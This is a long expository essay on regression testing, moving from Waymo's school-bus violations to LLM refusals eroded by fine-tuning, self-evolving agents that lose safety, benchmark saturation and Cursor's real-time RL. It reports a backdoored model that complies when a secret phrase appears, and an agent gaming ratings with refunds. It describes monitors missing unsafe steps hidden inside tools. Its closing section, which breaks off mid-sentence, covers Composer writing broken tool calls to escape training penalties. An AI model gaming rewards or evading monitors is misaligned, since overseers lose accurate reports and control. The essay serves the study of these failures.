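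Other kinds of failure may have existed from the beginning. The recall report concerns cars that were stopped or stopping and then proceeded, but Hafezizadeh said that some Waymo cars did not stop at all before reaching a bus. In the Atlanta incident, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left past the extended stop arm. The bus's predicted intentions might explain some of this behaviour, but Waymo's published explanation doesn't cover it in any detail.

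### What each count measures

The published numbers are easy to misread because each party counted something different. The Atlanta figure comes from a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

| Who counted | Number | Period | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | Citations that Waymo linked to the August fault |
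| Austin ISD | 19 | Start of school year to November 20, 2025 | Illegal passes of the district's buses, whatever the cause |
| Austin ISD | 24 | Start of school year to mid-January 2026 | Illegal passes of the district's buses, whatever the cause |
| Atlanta's public schools | 6 | Not given | Violations that the schools recorded |

Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, they would not account for seven of the district's first 19 violations. Some of those seven may have had the same cause but not led to a citation that Waymo knew of, and others may have had a different cause. The district's count also starts with the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo cars pass AISD buses 20 times, district says*. That was several weeks before Waymo broadly deployed the faulty release, so the count could include violations by cars running the previous version.

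Atlanta's low figure doesn't mean the cars behaved better there. Austin ISD has cameras on all 519 of its buses, whereas Atlanta's reports depended on someone seeing the car, as Koopman points out.

The fix does seem to have helped in Austin. The school district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to November 20 and five in total over the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. These numbers are small, but they fit Waymo's statement, reported by Claims Journal (2026) in January, that the updates had "meaningfully improved" its cars' performance around school buses. The fix may have lowered the failure probability q_t(x) without bringing it close to zero.

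Waymo and Koopman disagree about how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than people are. Koopman's rough calculation put their rate of violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but a fair comparison also needs the number of times that Waymo's cars, and everyone else's, met a stopped school bus.

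### The federal investigations

NHTSA asked Waymo for its share of that information in December 2025, along with much of what the recall report left out. It requested the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, every relevant test and its results, and every relevant design change since March 2020. It also asked for the software version involved in each incident, and the criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a bus. With these records, investigators could check whether Waymo had tested the August release on stopped school buses, and whether the later violations came from the original fault.

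NHTSA's definition of an incident is broader than the fault in the recall. It includes passing any bus that has its stop arm out or is preparing to load or unload, doing so, or just finishing. The remote assistant's mistake therefore falls within NHTSA's investigation even if it had nothing to do with the prediction method.

The violations continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added an incident from March 25, 2026, to its investigation. On November 6, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall's fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars and will also examine what caused the incidents after the fix. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix.

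That majority doesn't show that the problem got worse, because the faulty release was in broad use for only about two months, while NHTSA had almost a year after the fix to collect reports. In Austin, most of the violations recorded by mid-January had happened before the fix was complete or within three days of it. NHTSA's total must therefore include many later incidents, or incidents that the district did not count. Outsiders can't check which, because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as the news site Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

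Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The NTSB's investigation was also still open in November 2026.

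## Do safety fixes survive later learning?

Waymo repaired its school-bus fault by changing which of two rules takes priority. Developers of language models often have no such rule to change. To stop a chatbot from helping with a harmful request, they train it on examples of refusals, expecting it to refuse similar requests. This learned safeguard can cover far more than the listed cases, but if a later update weakens it, many of those cases can fail at once.

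### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Companies often fine-tune a general model for their own purposes, such as tutoring. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

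They then trained two models for a single pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and, even with Meta's recommended settings, from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Refusals involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most. A catalogue with few cases of those kinds would have understated the loss.

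Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 refusals into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1%, still four times the original.

Qi and colleagues also showed that a retest can miss deliberate tampering. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase was present. Its answers received the worst grade on 4.2% of the ordinary test prompts and on 63.3% of the same prompts with the phrase added. A developer who reran only the ordinary prompts would have seen little wrong.

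### How easily refusals break

Those models are long out of date, but researchers have found the same weakness in newer open-weight ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

They also made two versions of each model with extra refusal training, and both passed the whole safety test before the harmless training began. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from the Llama versions. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

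| Llama version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The version with 256 extra examples had a perfect score beforehand, yet after every kind of harmless training it did worse than the model as released. A perfect score was therefore no sign that the safeguard would last. LoRA prevented most of the early damage but much less of it after 5,000 examples. (It worked better on Qwen, where the released model reached only 9.1% after 5,000.)

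General ability also fell, though by less. Training all the weights on 100 examples cut the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%.

The new training may cause the damage by pushing the weights in a direction that directly opposes refusal. To test this, Guo and colleagues selected the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with the safety training. After training on them, the released model still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of the prompts, compared with 76.2% after training on a random selection. Careful selection reduces the damage, but ordinary data can still do much of it without conflicting unusually with the safety training.

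The researchers' explanation is that the model still detects harmful requests but no longer acts on that detection. In the damaged model, the internal signal for refusing still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Copying the undamaged model's final-layer activity into the damaged model at the point where the answer begins restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take spoken input. Fine-tuning suppressed refusal, although the models could still detect harm.

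If the knowledge survives, repair should take little training, and it did. Ten refusal examples brought the unsafe share back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. But the developer has to notice the loss first, and the repair may not last. The version with 256 extra examples had also reached 0% through a small amount of refusal training, and training on 100 harmless examples undid it.

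### How much depends on the training method

Much of this damage may be avoidable. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame poor training settings for a large part of it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, and got unsafe answers to 16.0% of harmful prompts. Better settings, including step size and batch size, reduced this to 4.6% without a loss of quality on ordinary requests.

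They reduced it further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights. If θ_t are the weights after training step t, the average a_t is

a_t = η a_(t−1) + (1 − η) θ_t

where η is between 0 and 1. A value close to 1 makes the average move slowly away from the original model, which protects it from abrupt changes. The choice of data mattered as well. Training on ORCA, a third set of instructions, produced almost no unsafe answers even without these measures.

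These figures come from a crude test that counts an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. But they suggest that Guo and colleagues saw an unusually severe loss of safety because they trained all the weights with a step size that Kim and colleagues had found damaging in an older Llama model.

Whether safety fixes survive also depends on the kind of training. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on written solutions with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. They gave 1,418 harmful prompts to Qwen2.5 models before and after training on mathematics or code. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses by 24.8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2.

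The second average makes reinforcement learning look better than it should. The whole decline came from two trained versions of one mathematics model, which gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts before that training. In the other four models, the share of harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points. The fairest comparison is between three models trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The share rose by about 4 points in the one trained with reinforcement learning, and by about 15 and 34 points in the two fine-tuned on different sets of solutions.

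Cho and colleagues also worked out when reinforcement learning should leave safety unchanged. Suppose the model answers a prompt by following some line of reasoning r, which has a probability g(r) of earning the reward and a probability s(r) of being safe. In their model, ideal training multiplies the old probability of each line by a weight w(r) = e^(g(r)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. The expected share of safe answers then changes by

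Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the old model's lines of reasoning. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. If unsafe answers earn the reward more often, it is negative and safety falls. A reward for correct arithmetic probably comes close to the harmless case, since it gives no credit for answering a harmful request.

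Other researchers try to protect the safeguard directly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that preserves the internal patterns on which refusal depends. Models trained on school mathematics with this method kept much more of their safety than models trained with ordinary LoRA. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the rate of safety regressions during fine-tuning, because an acceptable average can hide individual failures, just as average accuracy hides negative flips.

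Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning can ever avoid weakening safety. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on combining safety with capability. Such limits could exist even if most of the losses seen so far are avoidable. The size of any loss is also hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety results varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. The newer experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how easily today's largest models would lose their refusals.

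### Agents that learn without changing their weights

A software agent uses a language model to carry out tasks such as editing code or booking travel. Many agents learn only by saving lessons after a task and adding those that seem relevant to the model's input before a later task. As the saved lessons accumulate, the same catalogue prompt can reach the model with different lessons attached and get a different answer.

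In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. The agent worked through a set of real software problems for three rounds and stored strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input.

Without them, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and complied harmfully with 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and complied harmfully with 20.6%. The researchers describe this as a 45% reduction in refusals, which is correct both in percentage points (45.0) and as a relative drop (45.3%). Harmful compliance rose by less, 20 points, because in the remaining 25% of cases the agent neither refused nor produced code that the test counted as a successful harmful result.

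That result came from one agent, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found smaller losses in safety in all seven models they tested. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. On one set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

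A longer input can by itself make a model less reliable, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the lessons with an equal length of extra general instructions. In the version where agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o's rate had risen from 37% to 51%, but with the longer instructions it was only 38%. The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the increase.

Agents can also become less safe through other kinds of learning. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for a better workflow for solving coding problems, again without changing the model. The resulting workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. As a result, this seemingly harmless workflow reduced the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%.

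The losses can be gradual or sudden. Some models in the same study retrained their own weights on coding tasks they had set themselves, and their safety declined slowly. A customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable for many rounds of simulated conversations, then failed abruptly around round 60. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

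### SEABench and its paired agents

A lower score after learning doesn't prove that the learning caused a particular failure, because agents behave somewhat randomly. To address this, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each learning agent with a twin that gets the same tasks but can't rewrite itself. Both act as personal assistants to a fictional user, whose emails, calendars, health records, finances and other data are in 89 linked files.

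The benchmark has 48 task sequences. Each has five ordinary tasks, which the agent can learn from, followed by five safety tests with learning switched off. The ordinary tasks contain no instruction to behave unsafely, and an agent can complete every safety test without breaking the test's safety conditions. The sequences cover four areas of life and work, and four kinds of harm: privacy violations, carrying information or permissions into the wrong setting, stating unsupported facts, and skipping confirmation or authorisation.

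In each sequence, the agent may rewrite itself in only one place. The researchers ran the benchmark with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the three models' combined results on the final safety tests.

| What the agent can rewrite | Final tests failed | A typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controller files, which hold its standing instructions | 93 of 240 (38.8%) | A new "always" rule takes priority over an earlier safety instruction |
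| Memory procedures, which govern what it keeps and retrieves | 89 of 240 (37.1%) | A note no longer records when or where it applies |
| Tools and skills, which it reuses in later tasks | 134 of 240 (55.8%) | A tool hides private details only if asked to |

The learning agents failed 316 of the 720 final tests, and their twins failed none. The researchers searched for failures, so a user should not expect these rates. For each sequence, they began with 12 candidate safety tests and kept five that the unchanged agent had handled safely. A program then revised each test up to five times to find a version that the learning agent would fail and its twin would pass. The researchers ran a similar search for ordinary tasks that led to relevant updates.

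The twins' perfect score is therefore largely due to the selection. A better comparison includes every version of the safety tests tried during the search. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the twins failed 833 of 3,435 (24.3%). Both failed on 591 attempts, only the learning agent failed on 514, and only the twin failed on 242.

In the terms used earlier for software updates, learning produced negative flips in 15.0% of the attempts and positive flips in 7.0%. Some of these flips are due to chance, but chance alone would tend to produce similar numbers in both directions. The excess of negative flips is therefore strong evidence that learning made failures more frequent on these tests. The size of the increase is less certain, because the program searched for tests that only the learning agent would fail, which may have widened the gap. Kimi K2.5 also judged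 all the tests, including those of the Kimi agents.

The learning agents also became more useful, completing 47.2% of the tasks on the final tests, compared with 35.7% for their twins. A developer who tracked only task completion would have approved the changes.

### Why a useful lesson becomes unsafe elsewhere

Suppose an assistant helps its user prepare for a medical appointment by gathering the appointment time from the calendar, the insurance details from a file and the doctor's instructions from an email. The user is pleased to have everything in one place, so the assistant stores the lesson "always gather all related records before replying". Later, the user's employer asks when the user will be back at work. If the assistant applies the lesson, it may include medical details in its reply.

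The lesson was good advice when the assistant wrote it. Sharing the records was acceptable because of who would read them and why, but the stored sentence includes neither. The user's praise showed only that the method worked for that task, not that the assistant had permission to use it for other people or purposes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, makes this distinction between usefulness and permission central to its account of how legitimate information becomes unsafe when reused.

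Lessons from ordinary work also mostly describe how to finish a task, since an agent that meets only harmless requests has little reason to record when it should stop. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a retrieved lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these cases involved either a general procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Retrieving more lessons at a time made GPT-4o's behaviour less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

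In a minority of cases, the lesson had only taught the agent to format its output correctly. The agent had seemed safe before because it couldn't carry out the task properly. This explained 38.9% of the cases examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated household. A catalogue that records only whether harm occurred would count this inability as a pass, and the case would reopen as soon as the agent became more competent.

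### Repairing what an agent has learned

The simplest repair is to tell the agent to treat stored lessons as references and make its own decisions. When Shao and colleagues gave their coding agent this instruction, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and its harmful compliance fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far from the original 99.4% and 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer, but the agents then began refusing harmless requests too.

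In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested repairs under harsher conditions. They planted misleading notes in agents' memories, covering 36 types of risk in seven areas such as health and finance, and simulated users who rewarded risky shortcuts. Over three rounds, the share of unsafe advice from Llama-3.3-70B rose from 83% to 90%. Because of the planted notes, these rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

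A safety instruction reduced the third-round figure to 65%, and adding a tool for correcting the memory reduced it to 49%. In separate tasks that involved using software, the two measures together reduced it only from 94% to 88%.

Another option is to leave the lesson in place and detect the harmful behavior it causes. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before it acts. In a test on Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures from controller files or memory, but only 54.8% of those from tools and skills. If an unsafe step is inside a tool, the agent can call the tool without writing anything suspicious.

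Blocking a harmful output leaves its cause in the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether repairs hold once an agent starts learning again, or on how to remove everything it derived from a bad lesson. By the time a developer finds and deletes the original note, the agent may have copied the lesson into a summary or built it into a new skill.

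## Why do old cases stop telling us anything?

An uninformative case is harder to spot than a reopened one, which fails when somebody reruns the catalogue. Because the uninformative case keeps passing, the developer has to work out that the pass means little.

A developer learns little when a new version passes a case that a faulty version would probably pass too. Suppose the developer thinks the new version is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a sound version always passes the case. If a faulty version would pass it only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the version is sound from 50% to 83%. If a faulty version would pass it 98% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 50.5%.

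### How a case becomes uninformative

The most welcome cause is that the system has improved enough to pass every variant of the case. Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports that by September 2026 the best model scored 97.0% and the third best 96.2%. The testing company Vals AI has archived the set as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

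Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 benchmarks, the shared test sets that researchers use to compare models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone might produce:

R = (s_1 − s_5) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

When S is close to 1, chance could easily explain the gap between the top models. In 29 of the 60 benchmarks, S was at least 0.7. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

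The count of 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. The researchers treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results. For the two SWE-bench scores above, this gives S = 0.98, whereas counting all 500 tasks gives 0.61. Counting every question barely changed the order of the 60 benchmarks, but it moved 82% of them to a different one of the five saturation categories.

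Saturation is a problem for ranking models, but Akhtar and colleagues point out that it can also mean models have mastered the task. A system may still fail a case that every recent version passed if an update damages it. The case stops being useful as a regression test only if a damaged version would pass it too.

That can happen if the system has learned the listed wording but not the behaviour. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on fresh variants of existing problems. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a widely circulated American mathematics competition, every model did worse, and average accuracy fell by 14.2 points. The average changed by about a point or less on two other sets of problems, so the rewriting probably did not make problems harder in general. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) changed the surface form of questions from MMLU, the knowledge test mentioned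 earlier, and found that accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across six models. In law and ethics, it fell by almost 20 points.

A model can pick up test questions before a developer starts work on it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked base models, which have had no later training, against 20 benchmarks. Some could reproduce whole questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A private catalogue is less likely to leak this way, but its owner may fix a failure by training the model on the listed case itself.

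The way a test checks answers can make this worse. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite their own saved skills, where each proposed change had to pass that skill's tests. When the tests required an exact match with a recorded answer, the resulting skills passed about 97% of the tests they had been checked against but only 71.0% of hidden paraphrases. When the tests accepted equivalent answers and also checked the agent's steps, the skills passed 90.3% of the paraphrases.

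Some situations stop arising in use. If a company replaces the booking tool its travel assistant uses, a case about the old tool's error messages no longer matters. But it is hard to tell whether a rare situation has disappeared. A fleet driving two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, covers 104 million miles a year. If a situation arises at random once every 50 million miles on average, the fleet will not meet it at all in about one year in eight (e^(−2.08) ≈ 0.125).

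The required answer in an old case may be out of date, or may have been wrong from the start. If a shop cuts its refund limit from 60 days to 30, an assistant that still promises 60 is wrong, but it will pass the old case until someone updates it. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 after auditing some of the tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. September's near-perfect scores may therefore partly reflect memorization, since a model that remembers the reference solution can pass even when the test rejects other correct solutions.

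Monitors, which watch a system in use, can go out of date in a similar way. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned on the released version may keep flagging inputs that the system has since learned to handle, while missing new kinds of failure.

Finally, a system may recognise a test as a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

### The pesticide paradox

Software testers noticed long ago that test suites lose their value. In the 1990 edition of *Software Testing Techniques*, Boris Beizer described a "pesticide paradox," in which every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it can't catch. *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (textarcana, 2011) reproduces the passage and its corollary that "test suites wear out."

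Beizer argued that programmers learn from the tests. When they hear which bugs the tests have found, they make fewer of those mistakes, so better feedback makes a test suite less effective sooner. The software improves, but its makers then build something more complicated, and the old tests are poor at finding the new bugs.

Testers now usually use "pesticide paradox" in a simpler sense, to mean that repeating the same tests finds fewer and fewer new bugs. *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), a tester's blog post, objects that this isn't a paradox, because rerunning a test doesn't create bugs, while spraying a field can increase the number of pests by upsetting their balance with predators.

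Beizer's explanation of the pesticide paradox applies even more strongly to systems that learn. A programmer who hears about a bug may become more careful in general, but a developer can train a model on the listed cases until it passes them all. The list may then stop revealing failures even though the underlying weakness remains. The paradox concerns finding new bugs, so it is no argument against rerunning old tests to check that fixed failures have not returned.

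### Choosing updates by their score on one list

A fixed list can wear out even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate updates, each of which handles 90% of situations correctly, and scores them all on the same 200 cases. Suppose also that the candidates make their mistakes independently of one another. Some will be lucky and score above 90%. The standard deviation of each score is

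√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 points. The best of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect the winner to score about 95%. It appears to fail one time in twenty but really fails one time in ten, and on 200 fresh cases it would score about 90%.

With 10 candidates, the best would score about 93% on average, and with 1,000, about 96%. A longer list of cases reduces the error. On 2,000 cases, the best of 100 candidates would score less than 92% on average.

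Some developers do choose among many versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. It did so on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The site allowed some companies to test many variants and publish only the best result. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.)

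The error can be larger if the developer uses each score to design the next candidate. According to Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, the error for k candidates and n cases is on the order of √(log k / n) if the developer fixes all the candidates in advance, but it can reach the order of √(k / n) if the developer adapts each one to earlier results. Keeping the cases secret doesn't prevent this, because each score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles. By 2024, ARC's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the risk.

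In practice, most studies have found much less overfitting than this theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest, and their scores on a hidden part decide the winner. If entrants had overfitted heavily, they would have scored much higher on the first part than on the hidden part. Even among the best entries, the difference was typically less than one point of accuracy.

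These results are less reassuring for a catalogue of 200 cases. The smallest visible test set among the most popular accuracy contests had 3,171 cases, while one of the few contests with a large difference had a visible test set of only 90. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports severe overfitting with small samples, even under a scheme designed to prevent it.

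Deliberate tuning can matter too. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics contest with almost 2,000 participants, in which one team semi-automatically adjusted its model to raise its public score. The team placed first in the public ranking but eighth in the final one.

Mania and colleagues offer one reason why reuse usually does little harm. Among the 66 image classifiers they compared, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When similar candidates get lucky on the same cases, all their scores rise together, so picking the highest doesn't exploit that luck. The 85% and 62% figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes, which would reduce the best score among the 100 candidates in the example from 95% to about 93%. Successive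 updates of one system may be even more alike than these classifiers.

Newer work also finds modest effects from ordinary tuning. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five datasets. For each type of model, they chose the best of 30 training settings by its score on either the test set or separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated average scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points but barely changed the ranking of the models. They tried settings at random, and note that methods that use earlier results to choose the next settings might overfit more.

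A stable ranking is enough to choose between two versions, but not to decide whether the chosen version is safe enough. If a developer requires a score of 95%, a version that truly scores about 92% could pass if its score is inflated by 2.8 points.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) questions another explanation for the reassuring results, that most scores don't affect what developers do next because they react only when a candidate clearly beats the previous best. When a test set reports several criteria, such as accuracy and safety, many more candidates can be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k to stay reliable in the worst case. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k.

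They then attacked four language-model benchmarks. They combined two real models into thousands of mixtures, each with a random rule for which model answered which question. They kept the rules that the benchmark's feedback favoured and combined them by majority vote. When the benchmark revealed an overall score only if it set a new record, the final mixture ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials on average. When it revealed a mixture's score on each task unless an earlier mixture had matched or beaten it on every task, this happened in 95.2% of trials.

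The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. But a catalogue's owner often sees the result of every case, which is more detailed feedback than the attacks used. A simple precaution is to choose the update using one set of cases and estimate its reliability on another set that wasn't used in the choice.

### Should developers delete old cases?

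Every case costs money to run, especially if it needs a long simulation or many repeated conversations. A reader commenting on the Google Testing Blog (2009) argued that tests "expire" and that teams should retire those that provide no value.

The argument for deleting an old case is strongest when its required answer is wrong, because the case can then block a correct change. Yi and colleagues planted buggy outputs in the histories of 60 agent skills, and their system wrote tests that treated those outputs as correct. The tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. When the system retired any test that contradicted a known right answer, the figure fell to 8%, while the rate of missed regressions rose by only 0.01. But this rule requires a reliable source of right answers, which a developer may not have for unusual cases.

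Deleting a case only because it always passes is riskier. Waymo says its cars had no trouble around stopped school buses until the August 2025 release changed how they predicted other vehicles' intentions. A test of that scene might have passed for years and seemed safe to delete just before it was needed. In the earlier illustration with 200 fixed cases, a working case had a 1% chance of breaking at each update and a failing one had a 5% chance of recovering. If the developer had deleted 50 working cases at the start, about four of them would be failing after ten updates without anyone knowing.

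Yi and colleagues found that old tasks covered by a skill's tests got worse after 4.0% of the changes an agent accepted to that skill, compared with 18% for old tasks the tests didn't cover. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that deleting a test removes protection.

A developer can also lose cases without deciding to delete them. Yi and colleagues' system regularly rewrote its tests from a sample of at most 64 past uses of each skill, so the sample might never include a rare use. By the end, the tests covered only 78% of the behaviours they had covered at the start, or 91% when the system carried over its most important tests.

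A developer can test a case less often or rewrite it instead of deleting it. The best choice depends on why the case became uninformative.

| Why the case is uninformative | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The system passes every variant | Test it less often |
| The system has learned the wording | Rewrite it |
| The situation no longer arises | Delete it if the situation has become impossible; otherwise test it less often |
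| The required answer has changed | Correct the answer, or delete the case if nobody can settle what the answer should be |

Running 50 cases after every fifth update instead of every update cuts the number of test runs by 80%. If an update makes the system fail a case, the failure goes unnoticed for two more updates on average and four at worst. That delay may be acceptable if the failure is a clumsy answer, but not if a car might drive past children getting off a bus.

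Rewriting a case means keeping the behaviour it requires and changing the wording or the scene. This can show whether the system learned the behaviour, but the rewritten case may be easier or harder, or may test something slightly different. If the system passed the original case and fails the rewritten one, the developer can't tell from that alone whether the latest update or the rewrite caused the failure. Running the previous version of the system on the rewritten case helps to show which.

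## How are failures found that the catalogue never listed?

A rewritten case still tests a known weakness. To find unknown ones, developers can monitor the system in use, replay real requests before a release, release a change to a few users first, or have a program search for failures. These methods matter most for systems that learn from their users, because such systems can develop a new failure within hours.

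### A coding model that learns from its users

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on people's reactions to the model's work, and how it can release a new version every five hours.

Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards, which score the model's behaviour, and adjusts all the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It then runs its test suites to check the new version for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases that version and starts collecting responses again.

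Cursor trains on live use because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer much better than the programmer. In a live comparison, this training made Composer 1.5's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* says that the tasks in CursorBench, one of the test suites, come from real sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and that the company refreshes them every few months. If Cursor released a version every five hours, it would test more than 400 versions on the same tasks in three months. Jain adds that comparisons on live traffic catch regressions the suite misses, such as work that passes automated grading but feels worse to a programmer.

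### How Composer escaped penalties

Cursor reported two failures caused by how it calculated rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands its model Composer writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call before training. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

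Some made-up numbers show the incentive. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer has a probability p of success, an honest attempt earns on average

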